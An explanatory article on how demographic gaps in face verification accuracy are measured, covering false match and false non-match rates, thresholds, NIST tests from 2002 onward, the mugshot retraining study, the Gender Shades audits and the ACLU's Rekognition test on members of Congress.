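# Measuring differences in face verification accuracy between demographic groups

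## Face verification, its two errors and gaps between groups

Face verification software compares two face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock the screen, and airport gates use it to check a traveller's live image against the passport photo. Engineers write the task as 1:1 because the software compares one image with one other. Researchers who sort the results by sex, age, race or place of birth often find more errors in one group than in another, and they have measured such gaps since the early 2000s. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs developers' algorithms on large collections of government photographs. Reported gaps vary a great deal, partly because the algorithms and the tests differ.

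### From two photographs to a decision

The software starts with two images, usually a new one from a camera and an older one on file. It finds the face in each and aligns it to the position that the next stage expects. A feature extractor, nowadays a deep neural network, then turns each face into a feature vector (also called an embedding or a template), a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. The software computes a similarity score from the two vectors, which is higher when the vectors are more alike. If the score is at or above a threshold, the software reports a match. Otherwise, it reports two different people.

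Developers train the extractor on very large sets of labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score for two images of the same person and lower it for images of different people. The finished network does not store a list of known faces. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's first full report on demographic effects, describe it as a generic extractor, usually applied to people whose photographs were not in the training data. How well it tells these people apart depends on the faces it was trained on, which is one reason to expect gaps between groups.

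The score has no natural unit, since each developer chooses its own scale. Grother's talk *Face Recognition* (2026) gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the company Idemia scored the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the photographs because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score as high.

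A score therefore can't be read as a match or non-match until the system's owner sets a threshold, which is a policy choice. Most owners apply the same threshold to every camera and every person, so testers who want to know how a system will behave also need to compare groups at one shared threshold.

### Two errors, one threshold

Testers measure accuracy on pairs of images for which they already know the answer. A mated pair is two images of the same person. A non-mated pair, or impostor pair, is two images of different people. Suppose the algorithm gives N mated pairs the scores u₁ to u_N, and M non-mated pairs the scores v₁ to v_M. At a threshold T, the two error rates are:

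FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) Σ H(uᵢ − T)

FMR(T) = (1/M) Σ H(vᵢ − T)

H(x) equals 1 when x is zero or more and 0 when x is negative, so each sum counts the scores that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that score below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above it.

An invented test with 1,000,000 non-mated pairs and 10,000 mated pairs shows how the threshold trades one error for the other.

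| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.001% | 200 | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 removes 990 false matches and adds 180 false non-matches. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can lower both error rates at once, by separating the two sets of scores further.

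Testers usually choose a tolerable FMR first, typically between one in a hundred and one in a million, and then set the threshold so that only that share of non-mated pairs is accepted. In the invented test, an FMR of 0.01% puts the threshold at the hundredth-highest non-mated score. The threshold therefore depends on which people are in the non-mated pairs.

Current error rates are low when the photographs are good. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report, the best system in NIST's verification test as of January 2025 had an FNMR of 0.13% at an FMR of 0.003%. Over a million mated pairs and a million non-mated pairs, that is 1,300 false non-matches and 30 false matches. On pairs of police mugshots, the best algorithm at the end of March 2026 missed one mated pair in 500 at a much stricter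 FMR of one in a million. Apple also gives a false match probability of about one in a million for its Face ID phone lock, and says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The higher probability for children is a gap between age groups.

The two errors affect different people. A false non-match rejects the rightful user, who then can't unlock a phone or has to wait for an officer when travelling. Grother and colleagues class this as an inconvenience that a second attempt can usually fix, although a second attempt will help less if the person's face has changed since the photo on file. A false match lets an impostor in, which harms the system's owner and, if the system guards a phone or bank account, the person it belongs to. How much each error matters also depends on how often impostors try. Where they almost never do, as at some doors, the FNMR is the only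 rate that anyone will notice.

A single "accuracy" figure per group is therefore of little use for comparing groups. Members of a group with a high FNMR are turned away more often. A high FMR may cause a group's members no trouble at the gate, but it leaves them less protected against impersonation. Grother and colleagues asked evaluators to give both rates for each group at the system's fixed threshold, and complained that most reports covered only false negatives.

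Some failures don't count toward either error rate. A camera with too narrow a field of view may crop the top of a tall person's head, and the software may then reject the image before comparing it with another. A test that starts with stored, usable photographs will leave that person out.

### Identification and gender classification

Face identification, written 1:N, searches for one face in a database of many people, called a gallery. In the simplest design, the software compares the new image with every image in the gallery, so the chance of at least one false match grows with the size of the gallery. With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of a million strangers, that probability is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, if the comparisons are independent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running web page on group differences, cautions that some search algorithms do not work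 as a series of separate comparisons, and that testers have to measure those algorithms directly.

The errors also have different consequences in a database search. When an agency searches for visa fraud, a false match can bring an accusation against an innocent applicant, while a miss benefits the person committing the fraud. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition misidentification. Such cases start with a search for an unknown face, which is harder than checking a cooperative traveller against a passport, and the photograph is often much worse. Investigators may also set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. The algorithm's false-positive gap then no longer matters, because everyone's search returns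 the same number of candidates, and the outcome depends on the human reviewer.

Gender classification differs even more from verification. The software takes one image and guesses the person's sex or gender. It doesn't compare identities, so it has no mated or non-mated pairs and no FMR or FNMR. A classifier's poor accuracy on dark-skinned women is good evidence that group membership can affect software that processes faces, but it does not measure how often a verification system would reject those women or mistake them for one another. Grother and colleagues objected that people widely cited two studies of gender classifiers as proof that face recognition is biased, though neither study had tested face recognition. NIST's announcement of the report (2019) included Grother's view that any discussion of demographic effects is incomplete unless it separates these tasks.

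### What counts as a gap

A demographic differential is a difference between demographic groups in an error rate or in the distribution of scores. In 2019, John Howard and colleagues, who tested systems at a facility working with the US Department of Homeland Security, introduced separate names for these two kinds of difference. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) defines differential performance as a difference between groups in the distributions of mated scores, non-mated scores or both, and a differential outcome as a difference in FMR or FNMR at a particular threshold.

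Two groups can have different scores without having different error rates. As one specialist wrote in answer to the survey *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021), "in some cases differential performance may not impact outcomes." Suppose the highest non-mated score is 0.30 in group A and 0.38 in group B. At a threshold of 0.60, neither group has any false matches. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.35, group B will have false matches and group A will still have none. Kotwal and Marcel (2025) note in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* that two groups can also have a similar degree of overlap between mated and non-mated scores and still differ in FMR and FNMR, because the shapes of their distributions differ.

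Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) ran four algorithms on MORPH, a research collection of police mugshots, and found that both mated and non-mated scores differed between the African-American and Caucasian images. At one fixed threshold, the African-American images had a higher FMR and a lower FNMR, as one would expect if both sets of scores were higher for African Americans. Because each group had the higher rate of one error, there is no single answer to which group the algorithms served worse.

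Evaluators disagree about whether to compare groups by their scores or by their outcomes. Grother and colleagues call score differences inconsequential unless they lead to different outcomes. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, prefer scores. They argue that error rates depend only on the few pairs that went wrong and on a threshold that an owner can easily change, whereas the scores of all pairs reflect the algorithm itself. They illustrate this with two synthetic systems that have nearly the same FMR and FNMR, only one of which is likely to be fair to both groups. The argument has some force for a buyer who has not yet chosen a threshold. But false matches come from the highest non-mated scores, and two groups with the same average score can differ greatly there. Once a system is in service, score differences affect the people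 who use it only through the outcomes at its threshold.

The later international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), uses different terms. It calls gaps in error rates "differential performance", where Howard and colleagues would call them differential outcomes, and it calls gaps in scores "comparison score differential". "Differential performance" can therefore mean a gap in scores in a research paper and a gap in error rates in a test report that follows the standard.

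The standard lets testers report a gap in error rates as either a difference or a ratio. If one group's FMR is 1% and another's is 3%, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. Over time, one measure can change while the other stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of an algorithm that errs on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces, and a successor that errs on 1% and 2%. The difference halves from 2 percentage points to 1, but the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

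If 10,000 men and 10,000 women each use the older algorithm once, the men experience 200 errors and the women 400. With the newer algorithm, the men experience 100 and the women 200, so the women's extra errors fall from 200 to 100. If owners then install the system in twice as many places because it is more accurate, and twice as many people use it, the women's extra errors return to 200.

Which figure matters depends on the use. If one group has one error per billion attempts and another has two, the ratio of 2 has no practical importance. The Federation's paper nevertheless says it is too early to dismiss ratios, because a high ratio on good photographs may predict an equally high or higher one on bad photographs, where errors are common. This is plausible but hard to check, because there is no large collection of poor-quality photographs with known identities and demographic labels. The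 concern matters more for police searches than for phone locks.

Differences and ratios are both calculated from measured error rates, which depend on the test as well as the algorithm. Suppose one group has an error rate of 4% and another has 2%. The first group might have older photographs on file, or might have used a camera that underexposed dark skin. A clerk might have filed two people's photographs under one name, so that the algorithm was marked wrong for correctly calling them different. Or the test might have included so few members of the group that a handful of unlucky pairs accounted for most of its errors. The gap would look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. The ISO/IEC standard specifies how to measure and report a gap, but gives no guidance on how to find its cause. For two decades, testers have tried to determine when a difference between two measured rates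 shows that an algorithm treats two groups differently.

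## The first measurements of group differences, 2002 to 2012

Government tests of face recognition in the 1990s compared algorithms under different lighting, poses and delays between photographs, but not across groups of people. Their largest data set covered 1,196 individuals. In the summer of 2002, NIST and other US agencies ran a much larger test, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and analysed the results by sex and age for the first time.

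### The 2002 vendor test

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a test of systems from ten companies at a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia. Eight of the companies took the main part of the test. The organisers used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for US visas in Mexico. Consular staff had taken at least three photographs of each person with standard equipment. The archive gave each applicant's year of birth. A NIST employee recorded sex by hand for all but 91 people.

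The systems made far more errors than today's. In a shorter overview of the test, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) reported that the two best systems had an FNMR of 10% at an FMR of 1%, while the weakest had an FNMR of 66%.

The best-known results for sex and age were for identification rather than verification. The organisers put the earliest photograph of each of 37,437 people in a gallery and searched it with two later photographs of each person. They counted a search as correct if the person's own gallery photograph scored highest. For the top systems, men's identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher than women's. The average rate for the top three systems was 62% at ages 18 to 22 and 74% at ages 38 to 42, rising by about 5 percentage points per decade up to age 63. The gap between men and women narrowed with age.

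These rates involve no threshold, so they are neither an FMR nor an FNMR. They also depend on who else is in the gallery. This one held many more young people than old, so it contained more faces similar to a 20-year-old's than to a 60-year-old's. Grother (2004), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report*, showed how large such an effect can be, using the 639 applicants born in China. When the gallery grew from 639 to 37,437 people, almost all of the added faces belonged to people born in Mexico. The identification rate of Cognitec's system fell from 86% to 73% for applicants in general, but only from 92% to 91% for the applicants born in China.

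Phillips and colleagues checked whether the make-up of the gallery explained their results. They built one gallery with equal numbers of men and women in every age band, and the sex and age effects remained. They also compared an all-male gallery with an all-female gallery of the same size, and the identification rate was again higher for men.

For verification, Phillips and colleagues reported results by sex but not by age. They set each system's threshold to give an overall FMR of 1%, then measured error rates for men and women separately at that threshold. All eight systems had a lower FNMR for men, and four of them also had a lower FMR for men. The other four had a lower FMR for women, and Phillips and colleagues concluded that for these systems neither sex did better overall, because the answer depended on the application. In their closing list of findings, they left out this qualification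 and wrote that males are easier to recognise than females.

In percentage points, the gaps in FMR were about a tenth the size of the gaps in FNMR, but at an overall FMR of 1%, a gap of even half a point would mean a large ratio between the groups' rates.

To see whether the result depended on which people were in the test, Phillips and colleagues repeated the comparison on twelve separate sets of 3,000 people. Men had the lower FNMR in 93 of the 96 comparisons (eight systems on twelve sets). This is good evidence that the gap was stable within the visa collection, but weaker evidence about men and women in general. Gross and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2001, though on a data set of only 130 people. Phillips and colleagues did not know the cause, but suggested that men's facial hair might help, or that women's appearance might vary more from day to day. They also had no control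 over the companies' training data, but doubted that it was the whole explanation, since all eight systems had the gap.

The archive was unsuited to a study of race because 98.4% of the images showed people born in Mexico. Grother could only compare the Chinese applicants with the rest, and seven of the eight systems verified the Chinese applicants more accurately. At an FMR of 1%, the system from Identix had an FNMR of 6% for the Chinese applicants and 10% for applicants in general. Viisage's system was the exception, with FNMRs of 40% and 33%. Grother measured each FNMR at the threshold that gave that population an FMR of 1%, so the two thresholds could have differed. Elsewhere in the report, when discussing image properties such as compression, he argued for comparing at one fixed threshold.

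### Modelling several factors at once

Sorting results by one characteristic at a time can mislead. If the women in a collection are younger than the men, an age effect will look like a sex effect. Phillips and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the visa applicants by both age and sex, but dividing by ten factors makes the subgroups too small. A group of statisticians and computer scientists, mostly at Colorado State University, used regression models instead. In these studies, a covariate is any property of the person or photograph that might affect recognition.

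A common form is logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that the software recognises a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × female + β₂ × age + β₃ × eyes closed + …

Each coefficient β gives the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. Suppose the model estimates p at 90% for a man, and β₁ is −0.5. For a woman of the same age, in the same kind of photograph, β₁ multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, which lowers p to about 84.5%.

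Givens, Beveridge and colleagues, in *How features of the human face affect recognition*, related recognition difficulty to eleven factors, including race, sex, age, glasses, make-up and whether the eyes were open. They studied three very different algorithms. One reduced the whole face image to its main patterns of variation, one modelled the differences between two images, and one compared local features around points on the face. They fitted one model to the similarity scores and a logistic regression to the probability that the right person ranked first in a search. A change in whether the eyes were open affected all three algorithms in much the same way, but the effect of race differed between them. An estimate of the effect of race from one algorithm therefore could not represent face recognition as a whole.

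The same researchers, including Phillips and Beveridge, then studied verification in *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*. They used three algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government research competition held before the 2006 vendor test. They modelled the probability of successful verification from sex, age, expression, image resolution and focus, and again found strong effects specific to each algorithm.

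Their data show one reason why such estimates also change from one collection to another. According to Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study*, a web page that accompanies the paper, the analysis used 134,760 outcomes, but these came from only 351 people, with about 128 mated pairs per person for each algorithm. Having many pairs per person helps to measure the effects of focus and expression, which vary between photographs of one person, but sex does not vary in this way, so for sex the study was effectively a comparison of 351 people. The team used the usual remedy, a mixed-effects model, which adds a term for each person so that someone with an unusually difficult face does not count as 128 separate pieces of evidence. A few unusual people can still affect the estimates. The team removed all the outcomes for one person who had worn glasses in some of the studio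 photographs, because no one else had.

All the outcomes came from mated pairs, so the model covered only false non-matches. *FRVT 2006* (Beveridge, Givens and colleagues, 2010) extended this work to three of the better algorithms from the 2006 vendor test. *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution*, by some members of the same group, later applied a similar analysis to false matches in video.

### Western and East Asian algorithms

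If race affected algorithms differently, one possible reason was that developers in different countries had trained them on different faces. Psychologists had long known of an "other-race effect" in people, who recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), Phillips, Jiang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the algorithms submitted to the 2006 vendor test.

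Five of the algorithms came from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea). Eight came from Western countries (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States). The team combined each set into a single "fusion" algorithm. Since each algorithm had its own score scale, they first put the scores on a common one. For a pair of images that algorithm k gave the score s_k, the fused score was

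s_f = Σ (s_k − median_k) / MAD_k

where median_k is the middle value of that algorithm's scores, and MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely they spread. Fusion averages out the quirks of single algorithms, but it also hides whether every algorithm in a set behaved in the same way.

In the first experiment, each pair had one photograph taken under studio lighting and one under uncontrolled lighting, for instance in a corridor. All the people were aged 18 to 35. The East Asian faces gave 4,858 mated and 200,256 non-mated pairs, and the Caucasian faces gave 13,812 mated and 3,345,592 non-mated pairs. At low FMRs, the Western fusion was more accurate on Caucasian faces, and the East Asian fusion was more accurate on East Asian faces. The effect was strongest at the lowest FMRs, where security applications usually operate. There was also a general advantage for East Asian faces.

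The effect was strongest at an FMR of 0.01%, the lowest on the published curves, where the evidence is thinnest. At that rate, about 20 of the 200,256 non-mated East Asian pairs determine the threshold, compared with about 335 of the Caucasian pairs. Phillips and colleagues also drew a separate curve for each race, using its own non-mated pairs, so the curves do not show what would happen at a single threshold for everyone.

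The second experiment compared the two fusions with people. The team chose 40 East Asian and 40 Caucasian pairs, half of them mated, all of medium difficulty, and never paired a man with a woman. Twenty-six students at the University of Texas at Dallas, 16 Caucasian and 10 East Asian, saw each pair for two seconds and rated how sure they were that it showed the same person. The team measured accuracy over the whole range of FMRs, not just the low end, as before.

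The students showed the usual other-race effect, which was large for the Caucasian students and slight for the East Asian ones. Both fusions were more accurate on Caucasian faces, the Western one by a much wider margin, so the reversal seen in the first experiment had disappeared. The algorithms' accuracy also changed more with the race of the faces than the students' did. With only 20 mated and 20 non-mated pairs per race, the second experiment is far weaker evidence about algorithms than the first. It does show that which faces are easier could depend on the range of FMRs and the selection of pairs.

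Phillips and colleagues thought training data was the most likely explanation. All the developers had taken part in the Grand Challenge, whose data was about 70% Caucasian faces and 22% East Asian faces. The East Asian developers had probably also used more East Asian faces of their own. The researchers could not check this because they had received only the finished programs, not the training sets. In its much larger 2019 tests, NIST found a similar link between a developer's region and its program's accuracy on different groups.

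### Mugshots, six algorithms and retraining

Testing the training explanation required an algorithm that researchers could train themselves. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) used one in *Face Recognition Performance*, along with five that they could not retrain. Their photographs were mugshots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, with records of each person's sex, race and age.

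The study used 102,942 photographs and compared eight groups, defined by sex (men and women), race or ethnicity (Black, White and Hispanic) and age (18 to 30, 30 to 50 and 50 to 70). Most groups had about 8,000 people for training and another 8,000 for testing, with two photographs each. The Hispanic group had only about 1,400 people for each purpose, and the oldest group only about 2,800.

Three of the six algorithms were commercial products, and the team did not identify which results came from which product. Two were "nontrainable", meaning that engineers had designed the features by hand and the software learned nothing from example faces. One of these, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with points on a circle around it and counts the resulting patterns in each small patch of the face. The other uses Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular size and direction. The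 sixth algorithm, 4SF, starts from local binary patterns and learns from training photographs which combinations of them best separate one person from another.

The team tested each group separately and reported accuracy at an FMR of 0.1% within that group. The table gives the corresponding FNMRs.

| Algorithm | Women | Men | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial A | 10.5% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
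| Commercial B | 18.4% | 10.7% | 18.7% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Commercial C | 29.7% | 19.1% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 12.7% |
| Local binary patterns | 45.6% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Gabor filters | 44.0% | 31.8% | 38.4% | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| 4SF, balanced training | 27.0% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 17.0% | 13.7% |

All six algorithms had a higher FNMR for women than for men, and for Black people than for White or Hispanic people. The algorithms also did worst on the youngest adults. Commercial algorithm A, for example, had an FNMR of 8.3% at ages 18 to 30 and 5.4% at ages 30 to 50. Among the commercial algorithms, the most accurate had the smallest difference in FNMR between women and men (4.9 points, against 10.6 for the least accurate) but the largest ratio of women's FNMR to men's (1.9 against 1.6).

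Klare and colleagues used the nontrainable algorithms to test whether the commercial products did worse on women only because developers had trained them mostly on men. If so, an algorithm with no training should do equally well on both sexes. The nontrainable algorithms also did worse on women, and the team concluded that women were inherently more difficult to recognise. They suspected make-up, because the scores of mated pairs differed more between the sexes than the scores of non-mated pairs did. They ruled out face size, because the average distance between the eyes differed by only about two pixels.

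The comparison shows that a gap can arise without unbalanced training. But the word "inherently" is stronger than the evidence supports. The nontrainable algorithms compared photographs, so they could not separate properties of women's faces from other things that make two photographs of a woman differ more, such as make-up. Hand-designed features may also suit some faces better than others.

In the retraining experiment, training 4SF only on the group being tested lowered its FNMR for Black and White faces but not for women. When the team trained it only on Black faces, its FNMR on Black faces was 19.8%, compared with 21.6% after balanced training and 24.6% after training only on White faces. For White faces, the FNMR was 15.5% after training only on White faces, 17.0% after balanced training and 19.0% after training only on Black faces. Even when each group was tested with the version trained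 on its own faces, the FNMR was 4.3 points higher for Black faces. Same-group training also helped for the two younger age groups. For women, the FNMR was 28.5% after training only on women and 27.0% after balanced training.

Klare and colleagues suggested two uses for these results. Developers could train algorithms on balanced data, or an investigator could choose among several algorithms based on the apparent race, sex or age of the person in the photograph. They called the second option "dynamic face matcher selection".

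The study set the FMR to 0.1% within every group, so it could not show whether one group would have had more false matches at a shared threshold. A shared threshold can also change the FNMR result, as in the 2019 study of the MORPH mugshots, where the African-American images had the lower FNMR.

### What researchers believed by 2012

Researchers agreed most about sex differences. The 2002 vendor test, a 2010 NIST evaluation of seven commercial and three academic algorithms, and the mugshot study had all found women harder to recognise. Researchers also had fairly consistent evidence that young adults were harder to recognise than older ones. Most systems had recognised the Chinese visa applicants more easily than average, while Black people had been harder to recognise in the mugshots. The comparison of Western and East Asian algorithms suggested that racial differences depended partly on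 who had built the software. Many researchers thought unrepresentative training data was a main cause of the racial gaps, though they had to infer this for the commercial algorithms, whose training data they had not seen.

The sizes of these gaps are now only of historical interest. Even for men, the best commercial algorithm in the mugshot study had an FNMR about forty times that of the best recent system, even though its FMR was much looser. An algorithm that misses one woman in ten may be failing on ordinary changes in make-up or hair, while the errors of one that misses one mated pair in several hundred may have quite different causes. The argument from nontrainable algorithms also no longer applies, because current feature extractors all learn from photographs. Klare and colleagues expected their retraining results to hold for other learning algorithms, but they had tried only 4SF, which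 learns far simpler combinations of features than a deep network.

The findings about testing depended less on the technology. The covariate studies had shown that the gap between groups can differ from one algorithm to another. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, found that measured accuracy also changed substantially with the race of the people in the non-mated pairs. False matches had received much less attention than false non-matches. Of the studies described here, only the 2002 vendor test had compared the false match rates of two groups at the same threshold, and only for men and women.

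## Public audits and what they tested, 2016 to 2019

The 2012 mugshot study reached a much wider audience in October 2016, when Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a year-long investigation of face recognition in about 100 US police departments. They estimated that police could search the faces of 117 million Americans, about half of all adults. According to The Root's *Facial-Recognition Technology Affects African Americans More Often*, the researchers also found that most agencies did little to check the accuracy of their systems, and the researchers expected the technology to affect African Americans most. One reason, separate from software errors, was that police stopped African Americans more often and so ran more searches on their faces.

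The Christian Science Monitor's *Report finds racial bias in facial recognition technology* gave the figure that most readers saw, which was that facial recognition systems were 5 to 10 percent less accurate for Black people than for white people. Garvie and colleagues had not tested any software themselves. The figure matches the gap that Klare and colleagues found between Black and white people for commercial algorithms. Their study compared only misses, so it could not show whether an innocent Black person was more likely than an innocent white person to match someone else's mugshot. A miss can still harm an innocent person if police look at the top candidates regardless of score, because someone else's photograph is then at the top of the list.

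In 2016, more than 40 civil liberties organisations asked the US Justice Department to examine whether face recognition was adding to racial bias in policing. Over the next three years, researchers and campaigners tested commercial products and published the results with the companies' names.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had found that a face detection program could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then ran her profile photograph through several companies' online demonstrations. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, she recounts on *Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab web page about the project. To find out whether this happened only with her face, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products on a larger set of faces.

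Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested gender classification and not face recognition. Each product received one photograph and returned "male" or "female".

Existing collections contained too few dark-skinned women for the audit. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their legislators were women and because average skin colour differed greatly between the African and European countries.

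Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because people whom Americans call Black vary widely in skin colour and racial categories differ between countries. They rated skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so that a label off by one step would usually leave a portrait in the correct group. They took gender from names, titles and appearance. Later researchers have questioned how reliably anyone can judge skin type from a photograph.

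The three products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Phillips and colleagues had found that Western and East Asian algorithms did better on their own populations, and Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ to see whether this also held for gender classification. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
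|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The set contained about 271 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, so IBM's product mislabelled about 94 of the women and one of the men. Chance can't explain a gap that large. An overall error rate would not have revealed a gap like this, and neither would separate rates by sex and by skin type, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

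A more serious worry was that the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in lighting and pose and included 91 lighter-skinned people. In that set, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, so national differences in photography were evidently not the main cause. Skin colour might not have been the main cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Grother and colleagues cite later work at IBM, whose researchers concluded that skin type by itself had little effect on gender classification.

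### The companies respond

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in December 2017. IBM replied that it had been working for nine months on a new version with different training data and would release it within weeks. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in more research on bias. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018, a few days before the results appeared in the press.

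For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Most of the improvement was for darker women. The difference in error rate between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of the darker women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller American firm, mislabelled 22.5%.

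The audit may not explain all of the improvement, although the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that it does. IBM had begun its new version before it saw the results, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of progress is unknown. A company could also improve on one set of portraits without improving much elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini had kept the set private until their second test, but others later obtained it. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran newer versions of the products on it and found that Amazon's error rate for darker women had fallen to 3.3%. They thought the companies might by then have trained on the portraits. On MORPH, the mugshot collection, Amazon's product mislabelled 7.1% of images of African-American women and 0.5% of images of Caucasian men. The gap had shrunk a great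 deal since the first audit but had not closed.

### Members of Congress and 25,000 mugshots

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, tested face recognition for identification rather than verification. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, and searched it with photographs of all 535 members of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The test cost $12.33.

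Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, reports that 11 of the 28 falsely matched members of Congress were people of colour, which leaves 17 white members. People of colour made up 20% of the 535 members, or 107, so the false match rate per search was 11 in 107 (10.3%) for members of colour and 17 in 428 (4.0%) for white members, a ratio of 2.6. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* gave the error rate for non-white members as 39%, but that is their share of the errors.

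If the 28 false matches had fallen on members at random, about 5.6 of them would have been people of colour. The probability of 11 or more is

P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(107, k) × C(428, 28 − k) / C(535, 28) ≈ 0.013

where the sum runs from k = 11 to k = 28, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. That is about one chance in 80, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though not a far-fetched one. If two of the 11 had been white, the probability would have been 8%, and most statisticians would not have called the difference significant. The size of the gap is even less certain. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 5.4, which covers both a slight difference and a very large one. The test also can't support a figure for any single racial group, because the 11 came from several.

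Amazon's first objection was to the confidence threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that 80% was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, recommended 99% for police work in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), though he still described 80% as good for a broad set of general uses. He reported that Amazon had repeated the test with a gallery 30 times larger and found no misidentifications.

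Snow replied that every customer got the 80% setting because Amazon did not ask what they wanted the software for. In an ACLU statement, he added that Amazon's website showed an 80% setting for "Face-Based User Verification", which means checking that people are who they claim to be. In a second statement, the ACLU (2018) mocked the company for moving from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. It also pointed to a June 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with an Oregon sheriff's office to show how police could search arrest photographs. That post used a setting of 85%, and *About Face*, a timeline by the government watchdog group POGO, confirms this.

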